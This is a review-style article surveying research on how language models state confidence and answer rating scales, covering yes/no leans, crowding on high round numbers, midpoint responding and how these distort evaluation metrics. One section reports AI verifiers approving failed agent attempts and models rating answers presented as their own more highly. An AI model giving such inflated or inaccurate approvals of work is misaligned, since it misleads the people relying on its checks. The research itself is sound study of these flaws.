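The extra "no" answers in the ordinary wordings also arose partly because some models chose the first option too often in the neutral wording. That option was right for about half of the English questions, but three models chose it 80% to 88% of the time in the neutral wording, where it was always listed first. For example, when asked what contract clauses specified about liability, Llama-3.1-8B answered "Cap" for 1,241 of 1,246, although half contained no cap. When asked whether each clause specified a cap, it said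 "yes" to only 456, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 80%, so most of its additional "no" answers were correct. This doesn't explain all of the extra "no" answers, since Mistral-Small-24B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o said "yes" to only 37% or 38% of the plain yes/no questions, well below half.

These findings all concern judgements about texts, not a model's confidence in its own answers. Braun also tried only one prompt per wording for each task.

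### Which way do models lean?

Earlier results were also mixed. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, took 176 two-option opinion questions from an American survey panel and reworded each to suggest the first option. For example, they changed "Is the country more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak?" to a question that began "Wouldn't you agree" and suggested "more united". They asked each of nine models both versions 50 times. With the reworded questions, six models chose the suggested option significantly more often, by about 2 to 19 points, and one chose it significantly less often, by 12 points. The other two showed no clear change.

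For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the increase was 5.5 points. Misspelling the original questions, which should make no difference, changed the same model's answers by 12 to 29 points in the other direction, so the 5.5-point increase is hard to interpret as a habit of agreeing. Braun adds that "wouldn't you agree" is ambiguous, since it isn't always clear what a "yes" means. The rewording always suggested the first option, so the test has no reversed version that could separate agreement from a change of opinion.

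*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* avoids the last problem by using questions with known answers, about half of which are "no". One prompt states that a man must be at a party and asks whether it is true that he will probably be there. The right answer is "yes", or "no" if the question is instead whether it is false. The benchmark has 14,320 such prompts. Its bias score is a model's accuracy where "yes" is right minus its accuracy where "no" is right, so a model that always answers "yes" scores +1.

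Across 29 models, the scores ranged from +0.84 for Qwen3-0.6B to −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model. The larger commercial models were closer to zero but differed in direction, with +0.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, −0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and −0.34 for GPT-5.4-mini. Only nine models correctly answered more than half of the questions whose answer was "yes" and more than half of those whose answer was "no". The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so models that reason before answering may do better.

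The tendency to say "yes" also depends on the wording. "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?" have the same right answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "yes" to 24% of the questions in the "incorrect" form and 85% in the "not correct" form. For Claude Opus 4.7, the shares were 10% and 66%. A likely reason is that "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for confirmation, so "yes" means "yes, it is correct". People use such questions in the same way. This is a reason to reverse a confidence question by asking whether the answer is wrong rather than whether it is "not correct".

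### Approving the work of an agent

Models show a more consistent lean when they judge whether a task has succeeded. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested multimodal models, which process images as well as text, as verifiers of AI agents. The verifier receives the task, such as buying the cheapest product of a certain kind, with screenshots and a record of the agent's actions. It then rates the attempt as a success, a partial success or a failure.

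On about 1,300 attempts at web and computer tasks, the verifiers rated 80% to 96% of the successful attempts as successes, but only 34% to 78% of the failed attempts as failures. GPT-5 was the best at identifying failures and Gemini 2.5 Lite was the worst. Andrade and colleagues call this tendency to approve failed attempts agreement bias. It persisted across 28 versions of the rating template, including versions with reworded labels and criteria in random order. Across these templates, the verifier rated an average of about 70% of attempts as successes, when 57% were. Majority voting over several runs did not help much, because on failed web tasks a single run was right only 48% of the time.

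With step-by-step reasoning on the web tasks, the verifier caught 47% of failures when it could choose among three ratings, but 36% when it could choose only success or failure. This is relevant to yes/no checks of answers, which also have two options.

Andrade and colleagues distinguish agreement bias from a model's preference for its own output, since the bias also appeared when the verifier and agent came from different model families and the verifier was given no text written by the agent. But they did not also ask the verifiers whether the agent had failed, so it is hard to tell whether the verifiers tend to approve or just miss what went wrong. The verifiers could often describe what a good attempt should look like, and asking them to do so beforehand raised the share of failures they caught by up to 25 percentage points. At least part of the problem, then, was that they did not apply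 this knowledge when judging. These verifiers rated another system's work, and a model's confidence in its own answers could behave differently.

### Four answers that cannot all be right

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) studies confidence directly. Six open models were given multiple-choice questions with four options and asked how confident they were in each option separately. Only one option can be right, so the four ratings should add up to 100%. The researchers collected ratings with the type of yes/no check described above, with a percentage, and with seven labels from "very low" to "very high".

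They also varied who appeared to have given the answer. In one version the answer stood in the model's own turn of the conversation, and in the other it stood in the user's message. The average totals, depending on how they asked, were:

| Who appeared to give the answer | Total for four options | Average per option |
|---|---|---|
| The user | about 135–243% | 34–61% |
| The model | about 198–315% | 50–79% |

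The average rating for the user's answers should be 25%, but it was 9 to 36 points higher. Models favouring their own answers cannot explain this excess. Changing the author from the user to the model added a further 16 points per option on average with the yes/no check, 18 with percentages and 27 with labels. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

The direction of the effect suggests that the models were not mainly trying to please the user, because then they should have been more confident in the user's answers. However, the researchers placed all four options in the model's turn one after another, so at least three of the "own" answers were ones the model would not have chosen. The percentage prompts also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. The experiment therefore measures the effect of presenting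 an answer as the model's own, and a model might respond differently to an answer it had worked out itself.

A total above 100% has at least three possible causes:

- **Acquiescence.** If a model adds 10 points to every rating because it tends to agree, four options add up to 140%.
- **Uncertainty about each claim.** A model that knows nothing about the question may give 50% to each option in the sense of "I don't know", as people do, and the total is then 200%.
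- **Favouring one's own answer.** If the model treats each option as something it has said, it may rate all of them highly. This can explain only the difference between the two rows of the table.

The label scale makes the second cause especially likely. The researchers converted "medium" to 50%, so a model that answers "medium" for all four options gives a total of 200%. A model that assigns equal probability to all four options has no label for 25%. The nearest labels are "low" at 17% and "somewhat low" at 33%, which give totals of 68% and 132%. The other two formats don't have this gap, but their totals were also above 100%.

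Wang and Stengel-Eskin propose a more specific form of uncertainty, which they call suggestibility. When a model knows little about a topic, merely seeing a claim in the prompt may raise its confidence in that claim. In their example, a model that has never heard of the actor Kang Ji-hwan might be 60% confident that he was born in 1980 and also 60% confident that he was born in 1990. They point out that this need not be irrational, because each question provides different information. Someone who asks whether he was born in 1980 may have a reason for picking that year.

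Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the idea on 1,000 trivia questions. For each one, Qwen3-8B rated ten candidate answers with the yes/no formula, and the researchers added up the scores, allowing for candidates that meant the same thing. If suggestibility causes the excess, the totals should be higher on questions the model gets wrong, since it probably knows less about them. Both the mean and the median were higher, although some totals for wrongly answered questions were near zero.

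This result fits suggestibility but doesn't rule out ordinary acquiescence. Suppose again that a habit triples the odds of "yes". If a model is sure of one option and would otherwise give the four options 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the habit raises the total only to about 108%. If the model has no idea and would otherwise give each option 25%, the total doubles to 200%. A habit that always multiplies the odds by the same factor therefore also produces higher totals where the model knows less.

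Also asking how likely each option is to be *wrong* would separate some of the explanations. Those four answers should add up to 300%, and all eight to 400%. A model that adds 10 points to every answer would total 140% on the original question and 340% on the reversed one, or 480% together. A model that always answers 50% would total 200% on each, and one that favours its own answers by 10 points would total 140% and 260%, so both would reach exactly 400%. Suggestibility could still push the total above 400%, because "this option is wrong" is also a claim in the prompt.

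One small study reversed the question for models' own answers. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 99 trivia questions, then asked each model for the chance that its answer was right and, separately, the chance that it was wrong. After they subtracted the second rating from 100%, the two figures differed by 4.3 points on average for DeepSeek and 6.6 for Sonnet. Rephrasing the question without reversing it changed the ratings by 8.4 points for DeepSeek and 5.3 for Sonnet.

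The study does not report the direction of the differences, but the average lean towards high numbers can be at most half the size of these differences, or about 2 points for DeepSeek and 3 for Sonnet. When DeepSeek assessed its answers afterwards, its ratings were too low, averaging 78% when 91% of the answers were right. But both models got more than 90% of the questions right, and acquiescence might be stronger on questions where they know less.

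### Is "acquiescence" the right name?

Survey researchers identify acquiescence when a respondent accepts both a statement and its opposite. Llama-3.3-70B met this standard when asked "do you agree" and "do you disagree", as did Qwen3.8-27B in the cases where it stated a probability above 50% for both a claim and its negation. But Qwen often rejected both when the researchers used its token probabilities, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from mostly answering "no" to mostly answering "yes" when "incorrect" was changed to "not correct". Meyer, Garcia and Wulff also found leans towards both agreement and disagreement on personality questions.

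"Acquiescence" is therefore a misleading general description of models. It suggests a common tendency in one direction, but the evidence points to leans towards "yes" or "no" that vary with the model, the wording and the way the answer is read off. The verifiers' approval of failed attempts and the higher confidence in answers presented as the model's own are more consistent in direction, but neither study asked the reversed question that would show agreement regardless of content. For stated confidence in a model's own answers, the only reversed test used two models and easy questions, and its results allow for a lean of only a few points. A lean that small can't explain the large excess in the four-option totals, although those came from different models and harder conditions, in which most of the answers were wrong.

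## Do models crowd onto high and round numbers?

When models state their confidence as a percentage, most of their ratings land on a few high, round numbers. The most detailed evidence is in *Rescaling confidence*, which Dai and Wang later retitled *Beyond 0–100*. They gave six models 1,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, 1,319 mathematical word problems and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

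| Model | Most common rating | Its share of ratings | Share of the top three ratings | Distinct values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 15 |

Depending on the model, 89% to 97% of the ratings were multiples of 5. If a model used all 101 values equally often, the share would be 21%.

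Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found the same crowding in Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet when the models sorted texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. On 872 film reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95. Across four such tasks, the five most common values made up 92% of Qwen's ratings and 96% of Claude's. When the models could reason before answering, the shares were still 89% and 90%. According to *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that the stated confidence of older models was similarly concentrated, mostly between 80% and 100%.

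### What happens when the scale changes

Dai and Wang changed the rating scale in several ways to see whether models could express a graded judgement on any scale or would just keep producing the numbers they favour. Their main measure was a version of the M-ratio, which is meant to be 1 when the ratings reflect all the information that went into the answer.

Dai and Wang first varied the number of steps, using scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All six models had their highest M-ratio on the 0–20 scale and their lowest on the 0–5 scale. Switching from 0–100 to 0–20 raised the M-ratio by between 0.03 for GPT-5.2 (from 0.92 to 0.95) and 0.07 for the two Llama models. They suggest that the 0–20 scale has fewer round numbers for models to favor but still enough steps to express degrees of doubt.

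They then raised the lower end of the scale to 20, 40 and 60, and told the models that the new minimum meant "no confidence at all". On a scale from 60 to 100, a model that is half sure should answer 80. Raising the lower end to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 reduced the M-ratio for every model, from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3-30B.

Dai and Wang conclude that models treat numbers mainly as words and not as positions on a scale, but their own figures on the spread of the ratings suggest otherwise. They report how much of the available range the middle 90% of the ratings covers. The table converts this into points for GPT-5.2 and also gives the spread the model would have if it ignored the new range and if it rescaled its ratings correctly.

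| Scale | Spread if it ignored the range | Spread if it rescaled correctly | Actual spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| 20–100 | 12.4 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| 40–100 | 12.4 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| 60–100 | 12.4 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

On the last two scales, the actual spread is much closer to what correct rescaling would produce than to what ignoring the range would produce, but it is too narrow for all six models. So the models did respond to the new lower end, but they overcorrected and placed their ratings even closer to the top.

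The third change was to use unusual ranges. On the scales 0–73, 14–86 and 7–79, the share of multiples of 5 fell only to 68–83%, whereas equal use of all values would give about 20%. On the narrow range 3–38, 58–68% of the ratings were multiples of 5, and 9–21% lay clearly outside the range, so the models did not follow the scale for at least some ratings. The M-ratio on this range fell to 0.72 for GPT-5.2 and 0.40 for Qwen3-30B.

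Finally, Dai and Wang compared 0–100 with 0–97, a scale of almost the same length whose top is not a round number. The M-ratio fell by only 0.02 for every model, which they take as a sign that 100 is an especially strong anchor. The distribution of the ratings, discussed below, is more informative.

All of these experiments ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. This could create the crowding, because a model that gives 95 a probability of 30% and spreads the rest thinly over other numbers would answer 95 every time. Dai and Wang therefore repeated the multiple-choice questions with GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick at temperature 1, where a model draws each token according to its probability. Multiples of 5 still made up 88% and 81% of the ratings on the 0–100 scale, down from 94% and 89%, so the preference for round numbers is present in the probabilities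 themselves.

They also swapped the labels for GPT-5.2, so that the lowest number meant certainty and the highest no confidence. On the 0–100 scale, the M-ratio fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. This is one of the few tests that reverse the scale for a model's confidence in its own answers, and it suggests that GPT-5.2 can reverse its ratings and still separate right answers from wrong ones. The M-ratio can't show whether the model still favoured high numbers, because it is designed to be unaffected by that kind of bias.

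### How far to trust the 0–20 result

The advice to use a 0–20 scale is attractive because it takes no extra work, and it has started to spread. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the improvement as marked and consistent, but it relies on the same experiments, some of whose numbers contradict each other.

The clearest case is the AUROC for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Dai and Wang give as 0.79. They also report that 78% of its answers were right, that it rated 68.4% of its answers 100, and that 79% of those were right. Out of 100 answers, then, about 54 right ones and 14.4 wrong ones have the top rating. In the best possible case, the remaining wrong answers all have lower ratings than every right answer. But the 14.4 wrong answers at the top still tie with 54 right answers and rank above the other 24. Since a tie counts as half, the highest possible AUROC is

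1 − 14.4 × (24 + 54/2) / (78 × 22) ≈ 0.57

An AUROC of 0.79 would require about 89% of the answers rated 100 to be right. The separate figures for the three sets of questions allow an AUROC of at most about 0.58, 0.63 and 0.64, so averaging over the sets does not explain the conflict. For GPT-5.2, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.93, so its reported 0.88 is possible.

Gemini's entropy, a measure of how widely the ratings spread over different values, has a similar problem. If one value takes 68.4% of the ratings and three values take 92.1%, the entropy must be at least 1.16 bits, but the paper gives 0.95. Again, averaging can't explain this. For the entropies in the appendix to be right, Gemini would have to give its most common rating more than three quarters of the time on each set of questions. The accuracy figures for Qwen3-30B don't match either. It got 72%, 62% and 58% of the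 three sets right, which averages 64%, but the main results give 68%. These may be slips in a few tables, but they make it hard to rely on differences of a few hundredths.

Dai and Wang's M-ratio is nonstandard because they base both d′ and meta-d′ on how confidence differs between right and wrong answers, which makes it unclear what the ratio measures. In studies of people, d′ measures performance on the task and does not involve confidence. In *Metacognition tracks sensitivity following involuntary shifts of visual attention*, for example, it depends on how often people reported "clockwise" when a target was oriented clockwise and how often they did when it was not. Dai and Wang could not have calculated a standard d′ for their word problems, since these don't offer a choice between two options.

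Llama 4 Scout's M-ratio, for example, rose from 0.76 on the 0–100 scale to 0.83 on the 0–20 scale, one of the two largest gains. But its meta-d′ rose only from 1.52 to 1.55. Most of the gain must therefore come from a fall in d′, which works out at 2.00 on the 0–100 scale and 1.87 on the 0–20 scale. Worse task performance can't have caused this fall, because Scout answered slightly more questions correctly with the 0–20 scale.

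Dai and Wang separate high from low confidence at 90% or 95% of the scale, and this cut also falls in a different place on each scale. With the 90% cut, any rating from 91 up is high on the 0–100 scale, but only 10 is high on the 0–10 scale and only 5 on the 0–5 scale. On the 60–100 scale, a 95 counts as low. Some of the differences between scales could come from where the cut falls and not from the quality of the ratings. A measure that only separates high from low also misses the finer distinctions that a finer scale allows.

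The 0–20 scale improved calibration on the multiple-choice questions only slightly when each bin held the same number of answers. ECE fell from 0.051 to 0.048 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.078 to 0.075 for Maverick. With ten bins of equal width, the improvement looked much larger, from 0.082 to 0.054 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.115 to 0.082 for Maverick, but most of those bins are empty when the ratings crowd together.

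Merdjanovska and colleagues found almost no difference between a 0–100 scale and a coarser 0–9 scale. They averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers as they discarded the least confident ones first. This average was 0.713 on the 0–100 scale and 0.716 on the 0–9 scale for Qwen3-32B, and 0.771 and 0.773 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They did not test 0–20, so their result doesn't refute Dai and Wang, but it is no reason to expect large gains from a coarser scale.

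The crowding is well established, since two groups found it in eight models and on different tasks. The advantage of the 0–20 scale is still a hypothesis. Anyone who collects confidence ratings could easily test it on their own questions, preferably with AUROC, which doesn't require bins or a cutoff between high and low.

### How ties change the ranking of methods

Crowded ratings contain many ties, which limit a user who wants to accept a model's confident answers and send the rest to a person. If the ratings take only eight values, the user has at most eight cutoffs to choose from. For Qwen3-32B on film reviews, one cutoff rejects 23.6% of the answers and leaves the rest 97.9% accurate. The next rejects 39.7% and leaves the rest 98.7% accurate. A user who needs at least 98% accuracy must send another 16.1% of the reviews to a person, although the first cutoff misses that target by only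 a tenth of a percentage point.

Ties can also distort comparisons between methods. Researchers often plot the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share of answers rejected, and use the area under this accuracy–rejection curve as a score. When the ratings have few distinct values, the curve has only a few real points, so researchers have to choose how to connect them. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between points, while stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy flat until the next point.

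The choice of interpolation matters most at the right-hand end of the curve, where every answer has been rejected. Accuracy is undefined there, and by convention it is set to 100%. If a model gives the same rating to all its answers and 70% of them are right, its ratings are useless. Stepwise interpolation gives these ratings a score of 0.70, but linear interpolation gives 0.85 because it draws a line from 70% up to 100%. The fewer distinct values a method produces, the more it can gain from linear interpolation.

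Merdjanovska and colleagues calculated both scores for five methods with Qwen3-32B, averaged over their four tasks.

| Method | Linear (rank) | Stepwise (rank) | Share of the five most common values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement, four runs | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) | 100% |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) | 92% |
| Stated confidence, asking for two guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) | 93% |
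| Average stated confidence, four runs | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) | 45% |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) | 0% |

Sampling agreement falls from first place to last. With four runs it can take only a few values, so it benefits most from linear interpolation. It also fell from first to last among the four methods that could be tested with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Random ratings scored 0.652 with Qwen, which should be close to Qwen's average accuracy. If so, a constant rating would score about 0.83 with linear interpolation and beat all five methods, even though it contains no information.

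This is a strong argument for stepwise interpolation, which Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend. They found linear interpolation in the published code of several earlier studies, often because a common software function uses it by default. The scores in those studies may be too high for any method that produces few distinct values, including stated confidence. AUROC with ties counted as half avoids this problem, because a constant rating always scores 0.5.

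Merdjanovska and colleagues also propose a way to break the ties. When a model writes "95", it has assigned a probability to every digit it could have written in each position. Their method replaces each digit with its average over these probabilities:

confidence = 10 × (average tens digit) + (average units digit)

Suppose the tens digit has a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the units digit has an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. The averages are 8.7 and 4, so the confidence is 87 + 4 = 91, although the model wrote 95. The method treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true. It also requires access to token probabilities, which many providers don't offer.

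On the film reviews, the number of distinct values rose from 8 to 630. A user who wants 98% accuracy now has to reject only 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. The stepwise score over the four tasks rose from 0.713 to 0.736, which is about the score from averaging four stated ratings but takes a quarter of the compute.

The gain in discrimination was much smaller. AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE hardly changed (0.235 to 0.234). If rounding had removed a much finer judgement, undoing the rounding would probably have helped more. The digit probabilities may not capture that judgement, but the result suggests that rounding hides little knowledge about which answers are right.

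### End points, round numbers or well-founded confidence?

A cluster of ratings at 95 or 100 could come from extreme responding, heaping, or justified confidence. The experiments above can partly distinguish these causes.

Extreme responding doesn't fit most of these models, because their most common rating isn't an end point. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B give 95 most often, the Llama models give 90, and Qwen3-32B never used 0 or 100 on the film reviews. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-30B most often give 100, which is both an end point and a round number. The 0–97 scale separates these two properties, because 97 isn't round. Extreme responding would move their ratings to 97, but 94% of Gemini's ratings and 93% of Qwen3-30B's were multiples of 5 within the range, which leaves at most 6% and 7% for 97. Most of the ratings that had been at 100 moved to a round number below 97. If Dai and Wang's shares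 are right, this is heaping rather than extreme responding.

An extreme responder would use the bottom of the scale as well as the top, as people do. In the American survey of older people described earlier, a fifth of the answers about living to 75 were 0 or 100. A model's ratings of its own answers can hardly show this pattern, because a model seldom has a reason to give 0 to an answer it has just chosen. To test for it, researchers would also have to ask the model to rate answers it rejected.

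Models and people both heap their answers on multiples of 5, and people do it more. In the same survey, only 1.4% of the answers about living to 75 were not multiples of 5, compared with 3% to 11% of the models' ratings. Qwen3-32B's single exception on the film reviews was 98, close to the end of the scale, where many people also give finer answers. The main difference is in which round numbers they choose. People's most common answer was 50, and the models' was 90 or higher. But the questions also differ, since the chance of reaching 75 is often near the middle of the scale and the chance that a capable model's answer is right usually isn't.

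Rounding alone does little harm. If a perfectly calibrated model with judgements spread evenly over the scale rounded them all to the nearest 10, its Brier score would worsen by only about 0.0008. Crowding is harmful because when judgements of 80 and 97 are both reported as 95, the user can't tell which answer the model was more confident in.

Whether high ratings are justified depends on the task. On the film reviews, the 60% of answers that Qwen3-32B rated highest were 98.7% right. Most of these were rated 95, which was if anything slightly too low. Over all four of Merdjanovska and colleagues' tasks, however, its ECE was 0.235, so its ratings were much less accurate on the others. In Dai and Wang's study, each of the six models had the same most common rating on all three sets of questions. But GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 85% on the easiest set to 74% on the hardest, and its ECE rose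 from 0.07 to 0.10. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 72% to 58%, and its ECE rose from 0.16 to 0.21. This resembles the hard–easy effect in people.

Some high ratings can't be justified whatever the task. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes how a model may give one answer with 100% confidence and, when asked the same question again, a different answer with 95%, though at most one of the two answers can be right.

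The crowding is stronger on some tasks than on others, which is hard to explain by a fixed preference for certain numbers. Servajean and Servajean used a scale with five steps instead of 101 and found that GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 used the whole scale when judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, but not on the other two tasks. GPT-5 gave the lowest rating only once in 10,000 trials on each of those two tasks, and Mistral used essentially two of the five steps on one of them.

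## Do models retreat to the middle of the scale?

On an attitude scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the middle means "neutral", so it suits anyone who has no opinion or doesn't want to commit. On a confidence scale from 0 to 100, the middle is a definite estimate that the answer is as likely to be wrong as right. That estimate is often inaccurate even when a model has no idea of the answer. For example, a model that guesses blindly among four options should report 25, because it has a 25% chance of being right.

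Models could therefore overuse the middle of one scale and not the other, and the evidence suggests that they do. They often avoid the ends of the scale when they rate other things or answer on someone else's behalf, but they rarely give their own answers a confidence rating of 50.

Much of this evidence concerns compression, in which ratings lie closer together than they should. Compression can occur without midpoint responding, as when a rater turns every 5 into a 4 and every 0 into a 1.

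### Scoring clock drawings

Clinicians screen for cognitive impairment by asking people to draw a clock that shows ten past eleven. They score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had four models score 597 drawings from an American study of older people, with about 100 for each score. They compared the models' scores with those of vision models trained on human scores from the same study.

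GPT-5 scored 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0 one point too high, and 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5 one point too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only three of those 100 drawings a 5. GPT-5 showed the same pattern on a separate set of drawings from Thailand.

An error at the end of a scale can only go inwards, so counts of errors towards the centre need a comparison. GPT-5 erred towards the centre on 34.0% of all drawings, and the best vision model on 25.6%. Zhang and colleagues treat this difference as evidence of a central tendency, but GPT-5 also made more errors overall. Judging by their error figures, it missed the human score on about 57% of the drawings, against about 42% for the vision model, so roughly 60% of each model's errors went towards the centre. A better test is how steeply the average rating rises with the human score. GPT-5's slope was 0.049 lower than the vision model's,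 with a confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.096, so it compressed the scale only slightly more.

GPT-5's scores at the top of the scale may not reflect a response style. It gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4, but to only 22 that deserved a 5. These counts suggest that GPT-5 couldn't tell the two groups apart, or that its standard differed from the human scorers'. The prompt described a 4 as "reasonably accurate" and a 5 as "accurate", which leaves a lot to interpretation. Zhang and colleagues conclude instead that the model can award the top score but tends to avoid it. But reluctance alone would lower both counts and still leave more 5s among the better drawings.

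At the bottom of the scale, GPT-5's ratings look more like avoidance of the end point. It correctly scored 35% of the drawings that deserved a 0, and it gave a 0 to only two of those that deserved a 1. It could distinguish the two groups, but it used a strict threshold for giving a 0.

The researchers also tried two changes to the prompt:

- Adding 30 scored examples, five for each score, raised GPT-5's accuracy on drawings that deserved a 5 from 22% to 52%. On those that deserved a 0, it rose only from 35% to 41%.
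- Removing the clinical wording, in case it made the model cautious, lowered accuracy on the 5s to 5% and left the 0s almost unchanged, at 37%.

The examples helped most at the top, which again suggests that GPT-5 had not known where the human scorers drew the line.

This study measured scores for drawings, not confidence. Its 0 to 5 scale also has no middle option, and the models most overused 1 and 4, the scores next to the ends.

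### Answering as someone else

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 673 American adults each watched two short videos and rated each one on 17 seven-point items, such as boring to exciting. Two models received the same videos and a profile of each person, and predicted that person's ratings. The researchers averaged the 17 items into one score per video.

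Qwen 3 Omni's scores clustered near the midpoint of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.82, against 1.43 for people. Gemini 3 Flash's scores shifted downwards, with a mean of 2.66 against 3.51. The shift remained when the researchers swapped the two ends of the items. A preference for low numbers would then have made the videos seem more engaging, so Gemini apparently predicted that people would find them dull. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning both reduced the clustering, but step-by-step reasoning also pushed both models' ratings further down.

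Qwen's scores could have a narrow spread even if it did not favour the middle of the scale, because the test measured spread around Qwen's own mean, not how often it chose 4. Sensible predictions also vary less than the outcomes they predict. Squared error is lowest when the standard deviation of the predictions equals the standard deviation of the outcomes times the correlation between the two. People's scores had a standard deviation of 1.43 and a correlation of 0.24 with Qwen's, so the best standard deviation for Qwen's scores was 0.24 × 1.43 = 0.34. Qwen's scores varied more than this, so they were too spread out as predictions of individuals, but they varied too little to represent a diverse group of people.

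Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, counted middle answers. They used a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, with 68 items on attitudes to change, engagement and performance at work. They had 37 models answer as 100 of these employees, based on 11 facts about each, such as age, role and sector. To measure acquiescence, they averaged the answers to forward- and reverse-worded items so that the content cancelled out. The table shows how the models differed from people.

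| Model | Acquiescence (human standard deviations) | End points (percentage points) | Midpoint (percentage points) | Spread within a respondent (scale points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 37 models | +0.24 | −22 | +17 | −0.40 |
| Nova 2 Lite | +1.26 | −26 | +29 | −0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.69 | −24 | +17 | −0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.24 | −15 | +6 | −0.16 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +0.14 | −14 | +5 | −0.31 |
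| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.36 | −27 | +27 | −0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.54 | −26 | +23 | −0.44 |

The standard deviation of the answers within one questionnaire was 0.79 points for the average model and 1.19 for people. All 37 models chose the midpoint more often than people did and the end points less often. Acquiescence was higher than in people for 29 models and lower for eight, including all six Claude models.

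Instructions only partly reduced the models' preference for the middle of the scale. The standard prompt already included an instruction to use the full range, because several models had defaulted to 3 in pilot runs. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then gave six of the models a stronger instruction to use the extremes and vary their answers as a real person would. Midpoint answers fell from 37% to 32%, still well above the 21% for people. End-point answers rose from 4% to 10%, compared with 27% for people. Showing the models three real employees' answers made almost no difference.

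Here too, some of the compression may come from prediction. A model can infer little about a person's opinions from eleven facts, so it may fall back on the most typical answer, which isn't always the midpoint. For the statement "I don't like changes", 30 employees averaged 2.07 on a five-point scale, and GPT-5.4-mini answered 2 in 552 of 560 runs. Its answers hardly differed between people, even though it did not choose the midpoint, 3. The pilot runs look more like real midpoint responding, but in those runs too the models were filling in a questionnaire for someone else rather than rating their own answers.

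### How often do models answer 50?

Few studies count how often models state a confidence of 50, since most focus on the crowding at the top of the scale that *Rescaling confidence* documents. The available counts are low.

*Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (2024) has the most detailed count, for Llama 2, a family of models from 2023. On 1,221 commonsense questions, the smallest model gave a confidence of 0.5 only 78 times, the mid-sized one seven times and the largest once. The smallest model was right on 53% of the questions, so a rating of 0.5 would have been about right on average, but it gave 0.8 for 60% of its answers. On 1,728 harder questions, the largest model was also right 53% of the time and gave 0.5 twice.

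Among newer models, Qwen3-32B never used 50 when it sorted film reviews into positive and negative, even though 50 is the right rating for a pure guess between two options. Other studies don't report how often models chose 50 but describe the same lopsided pattern. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 rarely went below 50%, even when the researchers manipulated the input to mislead it. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), all five models gave mostly very high ratings.

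Peer review lets us compare models directly with people, because reviewers at some conferences rate their confidence in their own review from 1 to 5. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had five models review 1,000 machine-learning papers. The table shows the confidence ratings under a detailed prompt, then under a shorter one.

| Reviewer | 1 or 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
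| People | 9% | 33% | 46% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 99% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% / 0% | 17% / 3% | 83% / 96% | 0% / 1% |
| GPT-5 | 0% / 0% | 3% / 27% | 97% / 73% | 0% / 0% |
| OpenReviewer | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 77% / 81% | 23% / 19% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 61% / 22% | 35% / 77% |

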